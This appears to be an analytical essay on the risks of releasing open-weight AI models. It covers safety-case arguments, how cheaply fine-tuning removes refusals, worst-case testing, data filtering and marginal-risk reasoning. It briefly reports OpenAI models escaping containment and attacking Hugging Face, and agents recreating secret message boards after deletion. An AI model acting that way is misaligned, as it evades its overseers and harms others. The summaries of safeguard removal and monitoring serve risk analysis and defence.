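Nearly all the most striking evidence comes from closed models. Alpöge used Claude, and the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the organisations in Anthropic's review also involved models whose weights were not public. Muse Spark was still closed when Meta disclosed its incident. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open two months later, but the August break-in does not prove that the released model could do the same.

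The evidence about open-weight models is more limited. In February 2024 they could not exploit any of the 15 website weaknesses. In October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 81% on a hacking test. Such tests are usually tidier than real networks, so the score does not show that Kimi could carry out a long break-in by itself.

An open-weight model has also been useful in a serious security emergency. *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own machines to help it respond. The model was used for defence, but much of the skill needed to trace an attack would also help someone carry one out.

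OpenAI expects models from other developers, "including open-source ones", to match its own models' abilities soon. The company sells closed models, so it has an interest in making open ones sound dangerous, but it was also admitting an embarrassing failure. The forecast is plausible because open-weight models have generally been some months behind the best closed ones.

Meta's incident did not deter Zuckerberg, who published his essay in favour of open models and released Muse Glimmer five days after the company disclosed the break-in. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He asked what made Meta think that "they — or anyone — could control something exponentially smarter". He was asking about superintelligence, and a model as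 small as Glimmer is plainly not superintelligent.

### What is left of LeCun's position

In 2026 LeCun takes a more careful position than "complete B.S." He accepts that language models are superhuman at translation and some coding, but argues that they spread knowledge rather than generate it and will not lead to human-level intelligence. French Tech Journal reports that at VivaTech he called people who disagree on the last point "LLM pilled" and blamed the trend on companies that hire the same engineers and chase the same test scores.

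He is right that people use language models mostly to get at things other people already know, such as when they translate a letter or ask about a rash. The evidence from 2026 supports him if he means that models pass on existing knowledge more often than they discover anything, but the proofs contradict him if he means that models cannot generate knowledge.

It is still unclear whether language models can lead to human-level intelligence. After the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that superintelligence was arriving and urged people not to hand over control to it. According to Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. Their exchange shows how far Meta has moved since Clegg called its models "quite stupid". But LeCun has a point about driving, because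 the proofs and the break-ins took place entirely in text and code and are little evidence of whether a language model understands the physical world.

According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, LeCun and Randall Balestriero report in an October 2026 study that a small model can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. This supports LeCun's view that a different design would understand the world better, but it doesn't show that language models can't improve.

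Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of a future "country of geniuses in a data center". At VivaTech, LeCun predicted that there would be no such thing in 2027.

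## Why safeguards count for less once weights are public

The developer of a closed model can add *safeguards*, measures meant to stop the model from helping people cause harm. Whoever downloads an open-weight model decides which safeguards to keep, so a company that publishes its weights has to rely much more on showing that the model cannot do serious harm.

### Four arguments that a model is safe

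*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four types and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. An *inability* argument is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, as an infant is too weak to take the diamond. A *control* argument is that even if the model is capable of harm, measures around it prevent that harm, as a jail does. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the model could do harm but reliably won't, like an honest person left alone with the diamond. A *deference* argument relies on the word of AI advisers that have proved at least as credible as human experts.

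According to Clymer and colleagues, control and trustworthiness both require secure weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its controls, or retrain it until it no longer behaves well. After a release, a trustworthy model still benefits honest businesses that leave it unaltered, but its trustworthiness offers little protection against people who want to misuse it. Deferring to an AI adviser doesn't avoid the problem, because the adviser would still need a reason to think the published model safe.

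An inability argument still holds once weights are public because it has to show that models are too weak to be dangerous "even if they were open-sourced". Clegg and LeCun's limitation claim is an informal version. To make the argument properly, a developer first lists the ways people or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. The developer then sets harmless substitute tasks that anyone causing a catastrophe in those ways would have to master, and shows that the model fails them even after fine-tuning to improve its performance. Finally, the developer argues that its testers are about as inventive as real attackers, and that the model will stay incapable for as long as people use it.

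Meta's hacking tests of Llama 3.1 fell short of this standard because Meta had not fine-tuned the model to hack. The last step is also harder for an open-weight model. A developer can withdraw a hosted model if better agent software makes it dangerous, but it can't recall published weights. An open-weight model therefore needs a wide margin of safety from the start, which its developer could establish, for example, by showing that the model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous tasks.

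In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues largely agreed with LeCun about the models of the day, which seemed to them "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe. But they saw one weakness in inability arguments, which is that they stop working as models improve. A model able to automate half of all mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same forecast and adds that developers still lack well-established methods for the other types of argument.

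### What protects a hosted model

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can combine several protections, most of which depend on users having to go through the company.

| Protection | On a hosted model | After people download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | They last until someone trains them away |
| Filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | They work only if the user chooses to run them |
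| Monitoring | The company looks for signs of abuse | The company can't see what people do on their own machines |
| Account bans | The company cuts off abusers | There is no account to ban |
| Withdrawal | The company replaces the model or switches it off | Existing copies go on working |

Other companies can restore some of these protections. Many people will rent computers to run a very large model, and the firm that owns the computers can close a customer's account. But a determined attacker can choose a less careful firm or buy the hardware.

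Clymer and colleagues give a formula that helps explain why monitoring matters. Suppose a company shuts its model down as soon as it catches anyone trying to cause a catastrophe. If each attempt has a probability *s* of succeeding and *c* of being caught, the chance that one succeeds before the company catches any is *s* / (*s* + *c*). If *s* is 1% and *c* is 9%, that chance is 10%.

The developer can't catch any attempts on downloaded copies, so *c* is zero and the chance of eventual success is 100% however small *s* is, provided that people keep trying. Real attackers give up or get arrested, and the formula assumes that attempts are independent, although people learn from their failures. Still, a developer that can't catch attempts can reduce the risk only by making success extremely unlikely, which requires a model that gives attackers little help.

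The protections on hosted models are far from perfect. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's refusals through the fine-tuning service its developer sold. But the developer can repair such a weakness for everyone and act against particular users, as Anthropic did when it blocked scientists whose work could have supported weapons development.

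Comparing the abilities of open and closed models can therefore understate how much more useful an open-weight model is to a criminal. In 2026 British and American government agencies tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, ahead of earlier open-weight models, according to NIST, the American standards agency. The strongest closed models did much better. On 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, they gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

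But TechInformed reports that the agencies switched off the closed American models' outer safeguards for the test, though they are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses to help, has filters and reports suspicious customers to its developer.

### How cheaply people removed Llama 2's refusals

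Refusals are the only protection in the table that a developer can put into the weights. LeCun pointed to Meta's safety training when he defended Llama 2 to the Senate in September 2023. The following month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) that they had undone this training for less than $200, using a single graphics chip.

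Researchers assembled 783 harmful requests on subjects such as hacking, most of which GPT-4 wrote from the researchers' own examples. The largest Llama 2 chat model refused 744 of them (95%), and a version the researchers had fine-tuned to remove its safeguards refused 5 (0.6%). The fine-tuning did not make the model less capable, as its score on a broad test of knowledge went from 62% to 63%. Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the company's safety work in detail but did not discuss the possibility that people would undo this work by fine-tuning the model.

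Lermen and colleagues accepted that the models of the time posed limited risks of misuse, and cited the same RAND study as LeCun. Their result is therefore consistent with Llama 2 having been safe to release. But if it was safe, it was because the model was weak, and Meta's safety training did little to stop anyone with $200 and some technical skill.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. Safeguards therefore do protect against casual misuse. But one skilled person can remove a model's refusals and publish the result for everyone else, and people have done this with many open-weight models.

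Researchers have since tried to build *tamper-resistant* safeguards, meaning ones that are hard to remove. One approach, called unlearning, trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and as few as ten further training examples have defeated leading methods. The extra safety training that Meta gave Muse Spark Open is therefore weak support for releasing that model, unless Meta can show that the training is unusually hard to undo.

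### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can alter the model as an attacker might, to see how harmful it could become. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained private versions of the model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They criticised earlier open releases, including Llama 3, for judging safety by how often the released version refused harmful requests, although Meta had also run uplift studies with people.

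They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Further training easily brought the refusal rate close to zero and left the model's general abilities intact. They then trained one version further in biology and in using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

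OpenAI's decision depended partly on a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises to take stronger measures or not release the model. OpenAI calls its threshold "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared their altered models with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. In biology, they also compared them with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

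The training made a large difference on some biology tests. On long written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, it roughly equalled o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model.

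The hacking results were much weaker. The training produced at most a slight improvement, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In exercises that required a series of steps through a simulated network, neither gpt-oss nor o3 ever succeeded without hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, used its tools clumsily or gave up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge.

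OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss after its internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

In July 2025, a few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that it chose to treat as High capability in biology. It could filter and monitor use of that model, but not of downloaded copies of gpt-oss. So the company was willing to offer the public a more dangerous model through its own servers, while its case for releasing gpt-oss depended on the model staying below the High threshold.

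This was a much better inability argument than LeCun's, because OpenAI tested what an attacker could make of the model. But even a "worst-case" test can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as what the testers achieved. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were limited, that they had used simple agent software, and that they had not tried training the model on the biological documents OpenAI had originally left out. They also estimated that the model could solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles with 367 attempts at each. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but not someone searching for flaws in a private copy of a program.

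The conclusion also depended on the tools available in 2025. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, and people can combine gpt-oss with newer software that makes up for some of its clumsiness. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small open-weight models might reach High, and that releasing models safely would then probably require new methods.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

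A developer might do better to prevent a model from ever learning the dangerous material. OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss by roughly halving the amount of training text from several biology-related collections. Gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on twice as much of that text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Deep Ignorance*, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. They used Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, to draw up a list of suspicious terms. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version had a small AI model check some of the flagged documents and put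 the harmless ones back.

The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tasks. On the harder form of a biology test, in which they could not compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance. More importantly for open weights, they withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed. They were more than ten times as resistant as models whose safeguards were added by later training.

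O'Brien and colleagues noted that the attack still required few resources. It took 17 hours on two chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. They thought finding good data would be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing. The collection they used came from a project that had cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

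Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer. A model that has never learned virology can still read a virology paper and explain it. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that this may not matter much, since a person with the same search tool could read the paper too. LeCun's remark about Google was similar. The 2026 study in which novices did far better with a model than with the internet alone is evidence against both. O'Brien and colleagues found that it helped to add a second protection that made the model worse at using such passages, but fine-tuning combined with supplied text defeated every defence they tried.

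Their models were also small and weak, and were trained on about 550 billion tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. Later evidence on how larger models would behave is mixed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size. In its largest models, restoring the lost knowledge took up to 13 times as much text after filtering as after unlearning. But larger models also needed less retraining, relative to the compute used to train them, to recover what they had lost.

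*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a developer can remove every document on a subject and still leave related knowledge that makes the subject quick to learn. A chemistry graduate who has never read about nerve agents would need much less teaching about them than a novelist would. The developer therefore has to measure how hard the model is to retrain, rather than infer it from the list of removed documents.

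### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skill

Moonshot tried a similar approach on a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3 announced in October 2026. During development, Moonshot found that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company traced the improvement to security material in the later training data and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both before releasing the weights and kept the general programming tasks.

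Moonshot tested its attempt to remove hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

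The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose by almost 48 points over Kimi K3. The new training would have raised it by 57 points without the removal, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

One reason may be that Moonshot started late, since Kimi K3 already had some hacking skill before the new training began. Another is that hacking is harder to separate from useful knowledge than facts about pathogens are. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering works best against precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Finding a flaw in a program mostly takes an ability to understand programs, which Moonshot's customers pay for. Filtering is even less likely to help against fraud, because writing a convincing fake letter from a bank takes the same skill as writing a real one.

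These scores are also for the model as Moonshot released it. Testing how durable the reduction is would require fine-tuning the model on security tasks and measuring how quickly it regained the missing 9.5 points. Hacking puzzles are much easier to obtain than data on dangerous pathogens, although training gpt-oss on them did little to improve it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 81% rules out any argument that it is bad at hacking, and Moonshot didn't argue that. According to Maier, Moonshot said it did not want open weights to advance what AI could do in cyberattacks, and that the model was still behind closed models that had been available to the public for at least three months. But the developers of those closed models control their safeguards, whereas anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can run it without any.

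## Measuring the added risk against models already available

Moonshot defended Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying that stronger models were already on the market. This is an argument about *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what existing tools and models make possible. "Marginal" here means added, so a marginal risk can be very large.

LeCun thought that releasing Llama gave attackers nothing new because language models only repeat what is public. A developer can reach the same conclusion about a highly capable model if people can already download an equally capable one. This second argument doesn't depend on models being weak, so it still applies as AI improves, as long as somebody else has released a comparable model first.

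The measured added risk depends on the *baseline*, meaning whatever the developer compares the release with. The same model may add a great deal of risk compared with web search and none compared with Kimi K3. LeCun's baseline was web search. OpenAI compared gpt-oss partly with Chinese open-weight models, and Beam's developer compared Beam with Kimi K3.

### Six steps for judging one kind of misuse

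*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed method. Most of its 25 authors worked at universities and non-profits, and one, Joelle Pineau, worked at Meta. An analyst applies the method, which they adapted from computer security, to one kind of misuse at a time. The table gives the six steps and the paper's two worked examples.

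| Step | Finding flaws in software | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Say who would do what, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or governments search programs for weaknesses | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping software |
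| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders use the same tools and pay people to report flaws | Online platforms can take images down |
| 4. Look for evidence that open models add risk | No known attacker has succeeded this way with an open model | Open models let non-experts fake images of a chosen person, and several cases have caused clear harm |
| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk | Models help defenders find and repair flaws too | Many image models run on a phone, so nobody can stop their spread, but authorities can go after specialised versions |
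| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better tools and invest in using them | Older models will stay in use even if newer ones have good safeguards |

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in finding software flaws and considerable risk in faking sexual images. The second finding concerns image generators, not Llama, but it shows that measuring added risk does not always support release.

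The finding about software flaws is out of date, because researchers have since used AI to find critical flaws in programs as widespread as PHP. A new analysis might still show that open models add little risk, since closed models also find such flaws and defenders can use those models first. But someone would have to do that analysis, and the assumption that defenders will keep the advantage now matters much more.

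Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They concluded that those studies had not shown that open models increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong. An incomplete study doesn't show that open models are harmless either.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge most of the method's limits. The method doesn't weigh the risks of a release against the benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out AI takeover, which they called speculative, so the method covers misuse but not loss of control.

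### How the American government used marginal risk

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required a report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024, the month Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

NTIA's *Background* chapter, which sets out the method, counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must also be greater with powerful general-purpose models than with much smaller models or other technology, such as search engines. Finally, it must come from future releases and add to the risk from weights people can already download. NTIA included the last condition because nobody can withdraw published weights, so a restriction works best on models that are still private.

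Many organisations, including Meta, had asked for this approach. NTIA quotes Meta's submission, in which the company called for a "marginal risk analysis" that would compare open models with existing technologies and with closed models. So by mid-2024 Meta had a defence it could keep using as its models improved, because it didn't depend on language models being weak.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time". It recommended that officials collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act, while keeping the option to restrict some classes of model later. Officials should also track how long open models take to gain abilities that leading closed models already have, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

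NTIA was deciding whether the government should treat open weights more strictly than comparable technology. Whether a developer should publish a model is a different question, and NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it "wise to distribute an unsafe open model". It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might come only after its release.

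### Putting numbers into the argument

A simple formula shows what the comparison involves:

added expected harm = people who would try × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

Suppose that 1,000 people a year would try to cause an epidemic, that a new open-weight model would raise each person's chance of success from 0.001% to 0.003%, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. These numbers are invented. The added harm is 1,000 × 0.002% × 10,000, or 200 expected deaths a year. The release adds only a 1-in-50 chance of a successful attack each year, so in most years it would cause no deaths, but the average is high because a single attack would kill so many people.

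If an equally capable open-weight model is already public, attackers have a 0.003% chance with or without the new release, so the release adds no expected harm. But attackers would still cause 300 expected deaths a year, compared with 100 before either model existed.

If the only equally capable model is closed, the added risk falls somewhere in between. The closed model's filters and monitoring might limit an attacker's chance of success to 0.0015%, in which case publishing the weights would add 150 expected deaths a year. A developer who compares only test scores would miss the effect of these safeguards and wrongly put the figure at zero.

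The developer may also be first by only a few months. If a rival is certain to publish an equal model four months later, the release is responsible for only those four months of extra risk, or about 67 expected deaths. But a developer can't be certain of a rival's plans, and if the rival takes a year, the figure is 200 again. The release may also lead other companies to publish their models sooner by giving them something to build on.

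The inputs are hard to estimate. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. If those ratios applied to whole attacks, which is a big assumption, the best estimate would be 40 added deaths a year, and the top of the range would be 162. At the bottom of the range, the model would reduce deaths by misleading attackers.

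The formula also holds the number of people who try fixed. If a famous company's release led 100 more people to try, it would add 30 expected deaths even if an equally capable model were already public.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models in late 2026 range from about two months to six. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as each open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores came from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December and now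 the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

On Epoch AI's capability index, the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability separately in July, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model tested. A lower price lets attackers make more attempts, and capability scores alone don't reflect this.

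AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before anyone can download an equally skilled model without working safeguards. On this view, a release that trails the closed models by six months is safer than an equally capable one that trails by two months.

But the gap doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed models at its launch in 2024, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026. Yet Kimi is good at exploiting software flaws, and Llama was not. If the gap stays constant while the closed models improve, the open ones become more dangerous at the same rate, a few months later.

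### Where Meta's models stand

Meta advertised Muse Spark Open in October 2026 as the most capable American open-weight model. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed, but ranked it behind two Chinese models released in July and August, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Muse Spark Open was close to a third Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and somewhat better than GLM-5.2. Lambert estimated that Muse Spark Open and Beam had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without those two, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have outperformed every Western one. Ergo has since taken the American lead from Meta.

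The marginal-risk argument is therefore stronger for Muse Spark Open than it was for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 3.1 was close to the best model in the world when it was released in 2024, and attackers could download few others that matched it, so Meta's defence depended on the model being too weak to be dangerous. By 2026 Meta could point to Kimi K3 as a model attackers could already download, and could cite competition with China as a reason to release an American alternative.

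A model that ranks lower overall can still add risk, because an index averages many skills and the model may be ahead in a dangerous one. Popularity can also add risk. Lambert observes that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance, even when the Chinese models are released first. Most of those users are harmless, but if would-be attackers have the same preference, some who would never have installed Kimi K3 will use Muse Spark Open.

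### How small steps add up

Suppose that instead of one large advance, ten companies each release a model that raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.0002 percentage points. In the invented example, each release adds 20 expected deaths a year. If every company refused to publish a model that added more than 50, all ten models could still be released, and together they would add 200, as many as the single large release that the same limit would have ruled out.

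The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares the build-up of small increases in risk to the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly coming to the boil. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning about successive open-weight releases. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, adds that a company can always pass a test of added risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed, and that the increases multiply with the number of companies.

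Two companies can also use each other's releases to excuse their own. If they publish equally capable models at about the same time, each can say that attackers would have had the other's model anyway. Each can then report no added risk, even if the two releases together tripled the danger.

Courts have faced this problem before. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, yet courts in some countries would hold all five operators liable.

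In October 2025 Williams and colleagues found that the safety policies of at least six companies, including Meta, referred to competitors' models as a baseline. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Williams and colleagues feared that the least careful company could set the standard for everyone.

They also questioned whether releasing a second dangerous model adds no risk. For misuse, this is true only if attackers know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues thought the last condition was unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. The argument hardly works for loss of control. If each of two models has a separate 1% chance of escaping its operators' control, publishing the second roughly doubles the risk,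 however similar the models are.

### Replies to the objection

Once Kimi K3 is public, a developer such as Meta can argue that withholding a weaker model would make no one safer and would deprive honest users of a useful one. This is largely right for a single late release, although the release could still add risk by reaching more users or being combined with other models. The argument is a poor rule for the whole industry, because it only justifies releases that come after another company has already published a comparable or stronger model.

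To prevent a race to the bottom, OpenAI's policy required the company to confirm the rival's lapse rigorously, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". These conditions are sensible for a hosted model, but the last is very hard to meet with open weights, because people can also strip the safeguards from the more careful company's model.

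Matching the existing level of safety is a good rule only if that level is good enough. Supporters of the approach can also cite European transport regulators, who require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones, but trains were already acceptably safe when regulators adopted that standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature industries judge risk against a stable baseline, while AI developers variously use human performance, their own earlier models or their competitors' models.

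Better defences could also stop the risks from accumulating. If hospitals detect outbreaks sooner or software companies repair flaws faster, both the chance of a successful attack and the harm it does can fall even as models improve. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* makes this point alongside its warning about accumulating risk. But the company releasing the weights usually doesn't control those defences, so it should count only the ones that already exist.

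The best reply is to change the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the most dangerous models now available. It recommends that developers say which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. If risk rose in ten successive increases of 20 deaths each, a comparison with the fixed earlier baseline would show the full 200. A company could report both figures to show how much risk its own release adds and how much the whole industry has added.

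Meta's case would be harder to make against the fixed baseline, because Muse Spark Open may add very little to what an attacker can already do with Kimi K3 but probably adds a good deal to what an attacker could do in 2023.

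## Public scrutiny and balance of power as defences of open weights

A developer can say that a release adds little risk only if someone else has already published a comparable model. Zuckerberg and LeCun also argued that openness lets outsiders find a model's faults, and that when everyone has AI, well-meaning people can keep the others in check. These arguments would apply even to the first and strongest model of its kind.

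### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

Zuckerberg published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. He divided possible harms into unintentional ones, which nobody running the model wants, and intentional ones, which people use a model to cause. According to the extract in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, he thought unintentional harm covered most of people's worries, including "most of the truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios". He wrote that open models should be much safer in this respect because many people can examine them.

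He argued that greater computing power would protect against intentional harm by individuals and small groups. If everyone had similar models, he wrote, governments and large institutions "will be able to check bad actors with less compute", as TIME reported that week. Meta already protects its social networks by running AI on a large scale, and he expected the same method to work for society. As for hostile states, he argued that secrecy would fail against them anyway.

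He also used a mild form of the limitation claim. Because developers train models on information from the internet, he wrote, people judging the danger should start by asking whether a model can do more harm than search results can. Casey Newton of Platformer found the letter's arguments "sound enough today", when models could barely do more than repeat their training data, but was less sure how they would sound once open models could "reason, scheme, and execute complex plans". Newton was right to doubt the comparison with search results, which no longer holds for difficult technical questions. The arguments about scrutiny and computing power do not depend on models being weak, so better models do not automatically refute them.

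Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, objected to dividing harm into intentional and unintentional in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024). He pointed out that harm can also come from everyone following their own incentives. For example, a company might give its AI agents more authority than is safe because its rivals have. Nobody intends the damage, but an outside researcher couldn't find the fault in the weights.

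### What outside scrutiny can repair

Zuckerberg cited Linux as his precedent, the free operating system that much of the internet runs on. Anyone can read its code, and when someone finds a flaw, programmers repair it and users install the new version. For this to work with AI, outsiders have to be able to find a model's faults, and the people running the model have to want the repair.

Outsiders can find some faults in a model when its weights are released. They cannot read billions of weights as a programmer reads code, but they can test the model as often as they like and study its internal workings. In July 2026 Meta signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter which argued that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The letter had 235 corporate signatories by the count in Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*.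 The public learned of one such failure that summer because OpenAI chose to publish it. OpenAI's agents had set up secret message boards inside the company's systems and recreated them after OpenAI deleted them, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*.

Getting people to accept a repair is harder. Mowshowitz observed that what is safe for a Linux user is mostly safe for everyone else, and that a flaw mainly hurts the person whose machine has it. Linux users therefore have good reason to update. Someone using a model to write malicious software does not see its willingness to help as a flaw, and will keep the old version. Scrutiny can improve the advice a model gives to honest users, but it does little to prevent misuse. The signatories of the July 2026 letter conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are published, and that altered versions are "difficult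 to trace or reverse".

As models get stronger, people rely on them more, so finding faults becomes more valuable. But a dangerous ability found only after release can also do more harm. That is a reason for developers to give independent testers early access to a model before publishing its weights. Zuckerberg himself has since proposed that leading companies give the American government unfinished versions of new models so its engineers can look for security problems early.

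A supporter of open weights can reply that companies would choose their own testers, and that a few testers will miss things that thousands of independent researchers would notice. This is a good argument when the faults are subtle, such as a bias against speakers of one dialect, but a weaker one for the few dangerous abilities that testers already know to look for.

### "My good AI against your bad AI"

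LeCun gave TIME his version of the balance-of-power argument in January 2024: "it's my good AI against your bad AI". He expected the good side to have smarter systems, and he thought opening up the technology as widely as possible would speed up progress enough to keep bad actors behind. Zuckerberg assumed less in his letter, because he thought defenders could win with the same models as attackers, provided they had more computing power.

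LeCun also defended open weights on cultural and democratic grounds. In the interview he said that AI assistants would have to learn from people all over the world to serve every language and set of values. He thought people would contribute to an open platform but not to a company's private system. This argument gets stronger as models improve, because a better assistant will influence more of what people read and believe.

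This argument supports having good open models, but not publishing every model. A country that wants an assistant in its own languages can adapt an open model with very little knowledge of pathogens.

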